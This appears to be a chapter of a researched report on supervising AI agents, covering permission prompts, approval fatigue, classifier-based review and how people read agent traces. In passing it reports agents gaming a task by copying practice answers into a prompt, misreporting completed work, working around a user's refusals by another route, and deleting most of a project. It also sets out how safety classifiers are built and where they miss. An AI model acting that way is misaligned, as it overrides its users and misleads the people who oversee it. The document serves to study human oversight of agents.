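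At about 11:30 at night, an engineer suspected that leftover files were causing the problem and emptied the directory again, this time on the live server by mistake. The addresses of the two machines differed by one digit, "db1" for the live server and "db2" for the standby. The engineer noticed and ended the command after a second or two. This enforced stop worked, but by then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first account of the incident.

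The engineers then discovered that their daily backups didn't exist. The backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the mail server had rejected its warning emails. They recovered most of the data only because an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

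A mistake made in a different system, the one GitLab used to handle abuse reports, had contributed to the trouble. A troll had reported a GitLab employee, and GitLab accidentally scheduled the employee's account for deletion, which added to the load on the database. The company says the system made it too easy to overlook the details of the person reported.

GitLab planned to change the text at the start of each terminal line so that engineers could see more clearly which machine they were using. It also moved from daily to hourly snapshots and planned automated tests of its backups. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer delete command would prevent one kind of mistake but leave many other ways to lose data.

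### Hawaii: a cancel button that didn't correct anything

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which investigated, reported that the employee who sent it said he had missed the words marking the call as an exercise and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from the menu intentionally, although people often describe the incident as a wrong click during a drill.

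The software showed him a prompt to confirm that he was sure. The prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts, and a person who believes a missile is coming will confirm either one.

The alert went out at 8:07. The agency cancelled it at 8:12, which stopped it from going to more phones but didn't send a correction to people who had already received it. The agency had no message prepared for a false alarm. A correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Afterwards the agency prepared a false-alarm message and required a second person to confirm alerts and tests.

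### Citibank: three people and one misleading form

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

According to the court record of the dispute that followed, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", and enter an internal account to send out the interest and keep the principal inside the bank. They ticked only "principal", believing that was enough. The bank required three people to approve the payment, and all three made the same mistake.

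The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest payment the approvers intended would also have sent money out. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar prompts, isn't needed to explain the result. All three approvers checked the same form with the same misunderstanding, so the second and third checks added very little.

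Staff noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022, two years after the payment. Both rulings were about who owned the money, and neither required Citibank to change the form.

### Safeguards that work with either interface

A safeguard is most reliable in the software that carries out the action. AWS's minimum-capacity check applies whether the request comes from a typed command, a script or a button. For an agent, that software is the harness or the service it acts on. If the harness allowed at most 50 deletions per run, the office manager's agent would have to stop after deleting 50 of the 310 duplicates on its list, whichever interface she was using.

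Limits like this catch unusually large mistakes. They wouldn't protect a single important file such as "Budget (1)", and a limit on the number of targets wouldn't have caught GitLab's command, which named one directory on one machine. GitLab's objection to blocking commands is weaker for agents, though, because an agent that sorts documents can do without most commands, while an engineer may need to delete almost anything in an emergency.

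A delay before large changes would have helped GitLab, whose engineer saw the mistake within seconds, and probably Citibank, whose staff saw it the next day. It wouldn't suit every action, since a missile warning is useless if it arrives late. A delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the problem during it. For the shared folder, the agent could move duplicates to a holding folder for a week. The colleague who needs "Budget (1)" may well look for it in that time.

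Operators also need to see the effect of an action before confirming it. Citibank's warning could have shown the total leaving the bank, and GitLab's terminal could have identified the machine as the live database. A terminal can do this as well as a panel, because a command can print a summary and wait for an answer. This safeguard would not have helped the Hawaii employee, who knew what the alert would do but wrongly believed there was a missile.

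The operator has to prepare a way to reverse damage before the other safeguards fail. Hawaii's agency had to work out its correction while people were taking shelter. GitLab had several backup procedures but learned only during the emergency which ones worked. The office manager can avoid this by deleting an unimportant file and trying to restore it before she gives the agent access.

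## Approving actions before they run

How much harm a permission prompt prevents depends on which actions trigger it and whether the person answering can tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

### From tool call to answer

In the shared-folder example, the request to delete "Budget (1)" goes through six steps.

1. The model writes a tool call that names the delete tool and the file.
2. The harness compares the call with its rules. A deny rule refuses it, an allow rule lets it run without a prompt, and a call that matches neither usually leads to a prompt.
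3. The harness pauses the run.
4. The interface displays the request.
5. The office manager approves the call, approves it and saves an allow rule for similar calls, or rejects it.
6. After an approval, the harness runs the call and gives the model the result. After a rejection, it tells the model that the user refused, and the model chooses what to do next.

Many calls never reach the third step because a rule has already allowed them. The default rules differ between products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Three, including Gemini CLI, asked before changing a file in the user's project, while the other three, including Cursor, changed it without asking.

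Rules are less reliable when the agent uses the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness runs its own file tools, so it can identify which file a call will affect. For a shell command, it usually just compares the text with a list of patterns. A rule against the delete command "rm" won't stop a Python script that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of file misuse and identified such filters as a cause in 52.

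A rejection also covers less than a user might expect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but carried on another way, and the user couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The paper recommends that prompts let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For the office manager, that is the difference between "don't delete this file" and "don't delete any client budgets". The harness enforces the broader instruction only if she saves it as a deny rule.

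### The same request in a terminal, an API and a panel

In a terminal, the request appears as text below the conversation. The office manager might see the command `rm "Clients/Budget (1).xlsx"`, followed by the choices "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" and "no". To answer sensibly, she has to know that `rm` deletes files and normally bypasses the recycle bin.

A request made through an API may wait much longer for an answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its network, explains how to save a run and resume it. When the agent's code reaches a tool that requires approval, the software records the tool's name and inputs and pauses. After someone approves the call, the software reruns the code from the beginning. It takes the results of completed calls from a saved log, carries out the approved call, and continues.

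Cloudflare also lets developers hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. They can set a deadline, such as seven days, and schedule a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24 hours. A task can require several approvers, and Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same person.

If a request waits a long time for approval, the file may change in the meantime, which is rarely a problem with a terminal prompt. If the agent proposes a deletion on Monday and the office manager approves it on Friday, the deletion may remove a week's work that a colleague has added to the file. The developer can reduce this risk by having the program check, just before the deletion, that nobody has edited the file since the request.

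In a panel, the same pending request appears as a card with buttons. Cloudflare's sample panel for expense claims shows an amount, a description, the requester's name, and "Approve" and "Reject" buttons. A card for the shared folder could show the file's name and who last opened it, and the office manager would learn more from that than from the "rm" command.

The card shows only what the developer's program gives it. In Cloudflare's sample, the amount at the top of the card is a placeholder of zero, and the "Approve" button records the approver as "admin" regardless of who presses it. Unless developers replace both, the panel will look finished but show the wrong amount, and the record of approvals won't identify who gave them.

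### What the operator sees before answering

| Display | What it helps the operator judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw command | The exact text that will run | The effect, especially if the command starts a script |
| File difference | Which lines will change, and how | Actions that don't edit a file, such as sending an email |
| Predicted effect | Which files, people or services the action will affect | Anything the prediction misses |
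| Plan | Whether the overall approach is right | What each command does, and whether the agent follows the plan |

Zhong and colleagues give an example of a raw command that obscures a simple action. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words, though its only effect was to change one word. The prompt also included an option to skip future approvals for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose this option to save time would have stopped seeing prompts for much more than the edit shown.

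Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file setup.py.

A file diff is easier to check, and some evidence suggests that people who inspect diffs are more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected file diffs when reviewing code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, as the researchers suggest, or because careful people tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

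Predicted effects are harder to provide, since a harness often can't know what a command will do until it runs. Zhong and colleagues address this with YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent run commands but keeps the changes separate from the user's real files. The user reviews the actual changes at the end and either commits or discards them. They tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed fewer answers from the user.

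With this approach, the office manager could review the list of 310 deletions before any of them took effect. However, YoloFS works on files on a Linux computer, so her online storage service would have to offer something similar. YoloFS also can't take back an email. It can't undo an agent's reading of a password either, so it still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

Some harmful results come from a series of actions that each look acceptable. For example, it may be fine for an agent to read a client list or send an email, but not to email the list to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval prompt that links the current request to the earlier actions it builds on. Its experiment assigned 80 volunteers to four displays. Two displays contained identical facts, but one listed them by time and the other arranged them by their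 combined consequences. Comparing these two separates the effect of better organisation from the effect of more information.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

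The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
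|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5 percent), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15 percent). Six is a small number, but the result suggests that an ordinary prompt is a poor backup for the classifier. That conclusion also assumes that people would behave the same way if a classifier were also screening commands. The study did not test whether they would relax, or read more carefully if the classifier removed most of the other prompts.

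Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, and people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

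Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead, and the study has other limits too. The testers might have been more careful with their own files, or less careful if they hadn't known someone was evaluating them. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases. The study didn't compare a terminal with a panel, or one way of displaying a request with another, so it can't show whether a better approval prompt would have helped.

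Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that classifier review is better than constantly asking people. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

People did much better in an independent experiment, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Participants who approved actions one at a time rejected 142 of 238 overreaching actions (about 60 percent). They saw far fewer requests than many of Anthropic's testers, and the work wasn't coding. Either difference, or the wording of the prompts, could explain the better result.

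Yan also asked one group to write four rules in advance. Early in the experiment, this group blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. One reason is that, as Salerno and colleagues note, participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, so the decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. That figure includes only the actions their rules sent back to them, so it doesn't show that writing rules made them careless.

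### Approval rates and allow rules

According to Anthropic, people in everyday use approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. The company thinks many people approve prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely.

The study of 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent figure because every tester saw a command that they should have rejected. If nearly all the commands behind the 97 percent figure were safe, a careful person would have approved nearly all of them too.

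Users could also reject 39 percent of plans without thinking harder about them than about permission prompts, because a plan contains many steps and a user may reject all of it over one. Suppose users object to 3 percent of individual steps, the same rate as for permission prompts, and the objections are independent. They would then accept about 61 percent of 16-step plans (0.97^16) and reject the other 39 percent. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

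A better reason to think that plans suit human judgment is that they show the kind of mistake people most often step in to correct. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Researchers could test whether people also read plans more carefully by putting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice it.

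Many users avoid prompts by saving allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written one for shell commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were narrow, but many allowed any command starting with "python" or "node". These programs run scripts, and a script can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

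Other users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Switching to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, suspends the broadest allow rules so that risky commands still reach the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval before a delicate job may therefore get fewer prompts than they expect, so it helps to check the saved rules first.

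### How carefully people say they approve

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 107 practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People can misjudge their own habits, and the researchers think this last figure is probably too low.

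Most respondents said they pay more attention when the stakes are higher. They reported checking more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent) or when it is unexpected (63.6 percent). This suggests that a prompt for a rare and serious action may get more attention than the average prompt.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of the 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't replace action review, because an agent may read a password or delete a file without leaving any sign in the finished code.

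Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

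We can't tell from these answers how many of the approvals were mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. They didn't ask about saved allow rules, which change the prompts people see.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used behavioural records from code review, not permission prompts, and followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was reliable, so the higher approval rate isn't necessarily a failure. But the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

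When people stop reading prompts or turn them off, agents can do real damage. Zhong and colleagues found that inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information, with a few reports involving both. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

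The 290 reports came mostly from public complaints, so they can't show how often agents cause damage. They do suggest that excessive prompting causes harm by leading some people to approve dangerous actions without reading them and others to remove the prompts that would have let them refuse.

### How classifier review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Rules still allow routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the classifier, which uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether the user authorised the action. It isn't given the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also isn't given the results of earlier tool calls, because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

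The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4 percent, but it also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

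In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The same error could easily affect the office manager, because deleting "Budget (1)" appears to match her instruction to delete duplicates. The classifier has no information that a colleague needs the file, and it doesn't receive the earlier results that might show the two budgets differ.

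When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If the agent is running from a script with no way to ask a person, the process ends instead.

This fallback stops an agent from trying indefinitely, but the operator then has to judge the kind of action that the classifier kept blocking, which is difficult after ignoring the agent for two hours. On a very long run, false alarms alone could trigger the fallback. At a rate of 0.4 percent, 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 blocks.

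Cursor's version, Auto-review, gives its classifier more information. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that the classifier can open project files before deciding. It can therefore read a script before the agent runs it, though it may also read text that an attacker wrote. Cursor says the classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats include at least one interruption. Auto-review therefore rarely interrupts users, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses.

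Anthropic has compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested Claude models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09 percent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so most of the protection in this test came from the models and not from the classifier.

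Auto mode is now the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. In August, Anthropic said it intended to do the same for enterprise and API customers within about a month, but its October update still described the enterprise change as upcoming. Cursor has made Auto-review the default for new users, but existing users have to turn it on. People who set up either product before these changes may want to check which mode they are in.

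### When a person should still decide

Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that people must stay involved in deciding what an agent may do. Their strongest reason is that only the user knows some of the necessary information. Even a better model can't know that a client wants to keep an old budget if nobody has written it down. They also worry that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

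They supported the argument with their survey of production systems, none of which relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Industry practice supports their view less now that two major products use classifier review by default, but the point about missing information still applies. In a related study, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

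Anthropic also recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode doesn't replace it. That review is easy to justify when a mistake would be permanent. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their data, 40 percent involved at least some permanent loss.

But the study of 1,053 testers shows that adding an ordinary prompt to a serious action may achieve very little. For the person's approval to matter, the review must differ from routine ones. It should be rare enough that the person still reads it, and show what will change and whether anyone can undo it. The reviewer should also know something that the classifier doesn't.

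For the shared folder, the harness could let the agent read and move files freely, with a classifier checking anything unusual. It could collect the proposed deletions into one list for approval, grouped by client and showing who last opened each file. The office manager could send each part of the list to the colleague who works with that client. The person who needs "Budget (1)" would then see it before the agent deletes it, and would be much more likely to recognise the mistake than the classifier or an office manager who has already answered hundreds of prompts.

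## Reading what an agent is doing

When an agent runs without asking for approval, its operator has to notice mistakes in the trace, in a summary or in the finished work. This takes three abilities that are easy to confuse: seeing what the agent is doing, understanding why, and detecting errors. An office manager might see that her agent is deleting files, and understand that it treats files with similar names as copies, without realising that "Budget (1)" isn't a copy.

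People can have one of these without the others. The office manager might follow all of the agent's reasoning and agree with it, including the part that is wrong. A colleague who has never opened the trace might notice the error at once, because the file he needs is missing.

### One stretch of work in three displays

Suppose the office manager lets the agent delete duplicates without asking, and it is working through the "Clients" subfolder. In a terminal, she might see this (the example is invented):

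```
14:02:07  list_files    Clients/                   412 files
14:02:31  compare       names and sizes            38 duplicates
14:03:05  read_file     Clients/Budget.xlsx        ok
14:03:06  read_file     Clients/Budget (1).xlsx    timed out
14:03:09  reasoning     "Budget (1) is an older copy of Budget"
14:03:10  delete_file   Clients/Budget (1).xlsx    ok
14:03:11  delete_file   Clients/Logo copy.png      ok
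```

The log contains all the evidence of the mistake. The agent couldn't open "Budget (1)", assumed it was an older copy and deleted it. But in a full run, the failed read would be one line among thousands and would look much like the lines around it.

A timeline groups the same work by type:

```
List files                  24 seconds
Compare names and sizes     34 seconds
Read files                   4 seconds
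Delete files                38 seconds
```

The timeline leaves out the file names, the failed read and the agent's reason for the deletion. But it makes it easier to spot that the agent took only four seconds to compare 38 pairs of files. That is very little time to compare their contents, so the office manager could work out that the agent had relied on names and sizes.

A summary by requirement lists what the user asked for and what the agent assumed:

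```
Met          Delete duplicate files in "Clients" (38 deleted)
Met          Keep one copy of every file
Assumption   Files with similar names and sizes are copies
```

This summary is the fastest to read, and its assumption line is the most likely to remind the office manager of a client with two budgets. But the second line is false. If the software fills in the summary from the agent's own account, it lists the agent's mistake as a requirement the agent met and leaves out the failed read.

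Any of these displays could appear in a terminal or a panel.

### Finding facts in a trace

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people find information. Their AgentGUI panel, built at ETH Zürich, shows running agents as workers in a pixel-art office. Each agent's desk has several views of its work, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline and a terminal stream.

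Eight participants each read two finished traces, one in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for the open-source agent that had produced the traces. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as how long a step took or which files the agent had created. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds with the dashboard. They also answered more accurately with AgentGUI (93 percent versus 80 percent) and reported less effort and frustration.

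The experiment compared two graphical dashboards, so it provides no evidence about terminals. Both contained the same kinds of information, arranged differently. In the Hermes Dashboard, for example, participants had to work out how long steps took from the times on individual messages, while AgentGUI showed a chart. Participants answered questions about time 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI, and questions about output files 74 seconds faster.

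The study had only eight participants, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a low score of 50 percent on the dashboard affected the accuracy result. The time saving is less likely to be due to chance. To test it, they took each participant's difference in time between the two interfaces and reversed the signs in all 256 possible combinations. About six gave an average difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.023). The test doesn't show how much time other people would save.

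The quiz also told participants where to find the relevant information, help that an operator looking for mistakes doesn't get. In one of the four traces, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It copied answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which its instructions didn't allow. The prompt then scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the test. Someone could correctly say how long that run took without noticing that the agent had cheated.

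Participants couldn't intervene either, because the runs were already over. Zhao and colleagues list experiments with live human steering as future work.

### Finding errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, that tested error detection more directly. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent works in a web browser and the user can follow a text trace and screenshots.

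In the opening study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once. Together, they and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

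Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one participant's trace also contained a mistake. It recorded that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the trace more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake; the participant had to look at the cart.

The next study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, like the folder summary above.

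| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart showed the process most clearly but was the worst display for finding errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the fourth page, which a flowchart of the plan won't show. However, each display was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to question difficulty.

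For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. New participants judged four answers with this design and four with the original trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

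| Measure | Original trace | New design | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time over all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Accuracy over all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The participants who caught errors did so about 40 seconds faster with the new design. This result is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval ranges from much faster to slightly slower. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, because its interval extends down to about zero.

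The rise in accuracy from 73 to 77 percent with the new design was only two judgments, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the agent's 24 wrong answers with either design, so the whole gain came from accepting two more of its correct answers. With the new design, participants who missed an error were also more certain that the agent was right.

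Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added a tick by hand wherever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, even when the report was wrong.

In a real product, another model would probably have to fill in the ticks. AgentGUI already has an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria and checks each one against the trace and the agent's files. In one experiment, a single review by this manager raised a small model's task completion from 44 to 78 percent. But the scoring program only checked whether the required files existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager would notice that a file was wrong.

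All participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked at a large technology company and had used agents before. In the final study, they could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors.

### When checking feels sufficient

Misplaced confidence was also common in a study where participants could run and edit the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent defect", a mistake the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

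Participants readily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task with a silent defect:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
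| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these steps. The biggest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would probably not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have done so immediately, because the total should have been zero.

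The equivalent check for the shared folder is to open the two budgets side by side. Rereading the agent's list of deletions can't show whether the files were the same, even though it feels like checking.

In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Skill in Python seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

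After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. Their confidence hardly changed and they were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted. The improvement may be partly due to practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the drop in rejections that Anthropic found after testers had answered many permission prompts.

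Users expect serious failures to be hard to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 ways agents depart from what users expect, based on a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts. In one reported case, an agent claimed to have finished work on 15 files but had missed one. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of such failures and rate how serious and noticeable each would be.

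Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They considered an agent bypassing security controls especially serious and expected it to be hard to notice. They thought excessive flattery was much easier to notice, since it appears in the agent's replies.

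The survey collected opinions about written scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often people miss real failures. Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible. Users also can't report failures they never noticed, so hidden failures may be more common than the survey suggests.

### Watching while the agent acts

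The studies of finished work can't show how people behave while the agent is still working. Few of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched closely, but *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people do.

Dark patterns are deceptive designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a data-sharing consent box that is already ticked. For one study, researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. The 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. A split screen showed the agent's plan in text alongside its actions on the website.

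Participants watched a recording. They could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. They couldn't correct the agent and see it carry on.

Supervising the agent narrowed participants' attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed misleading claims about the others. One realised later that the agent had picked a smaller trash bag than they would have chosen. Eight described switching between the two halves of the screen and often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of tasks when they supervised the agent, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone.

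But in most tasks, participants avoided the dark patterns more often when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that participants did better in 14 of the 16 tasks, though their detailed results show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. For example, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent with a pre-ticked box. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough.

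The improvement was partly due to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they avoided the trick without necessarily knowing it was there.

The agent also contributed to some of this success. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five. With a supervisor, avoidance was above 90 percent for each of those 11 and ranged from 25 to 82 percent for the other five. Those five were also the hardest for people working alone, and people did better on four of them when supervising. A well-placed question from the agent may therefore direct a person's attention to the right part of the page, but it doesn't ensure the right answer.

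### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a terminal with a panel. A limited search of research papers published since June 2025 also found no controlled comparison of the two for supervising agents.

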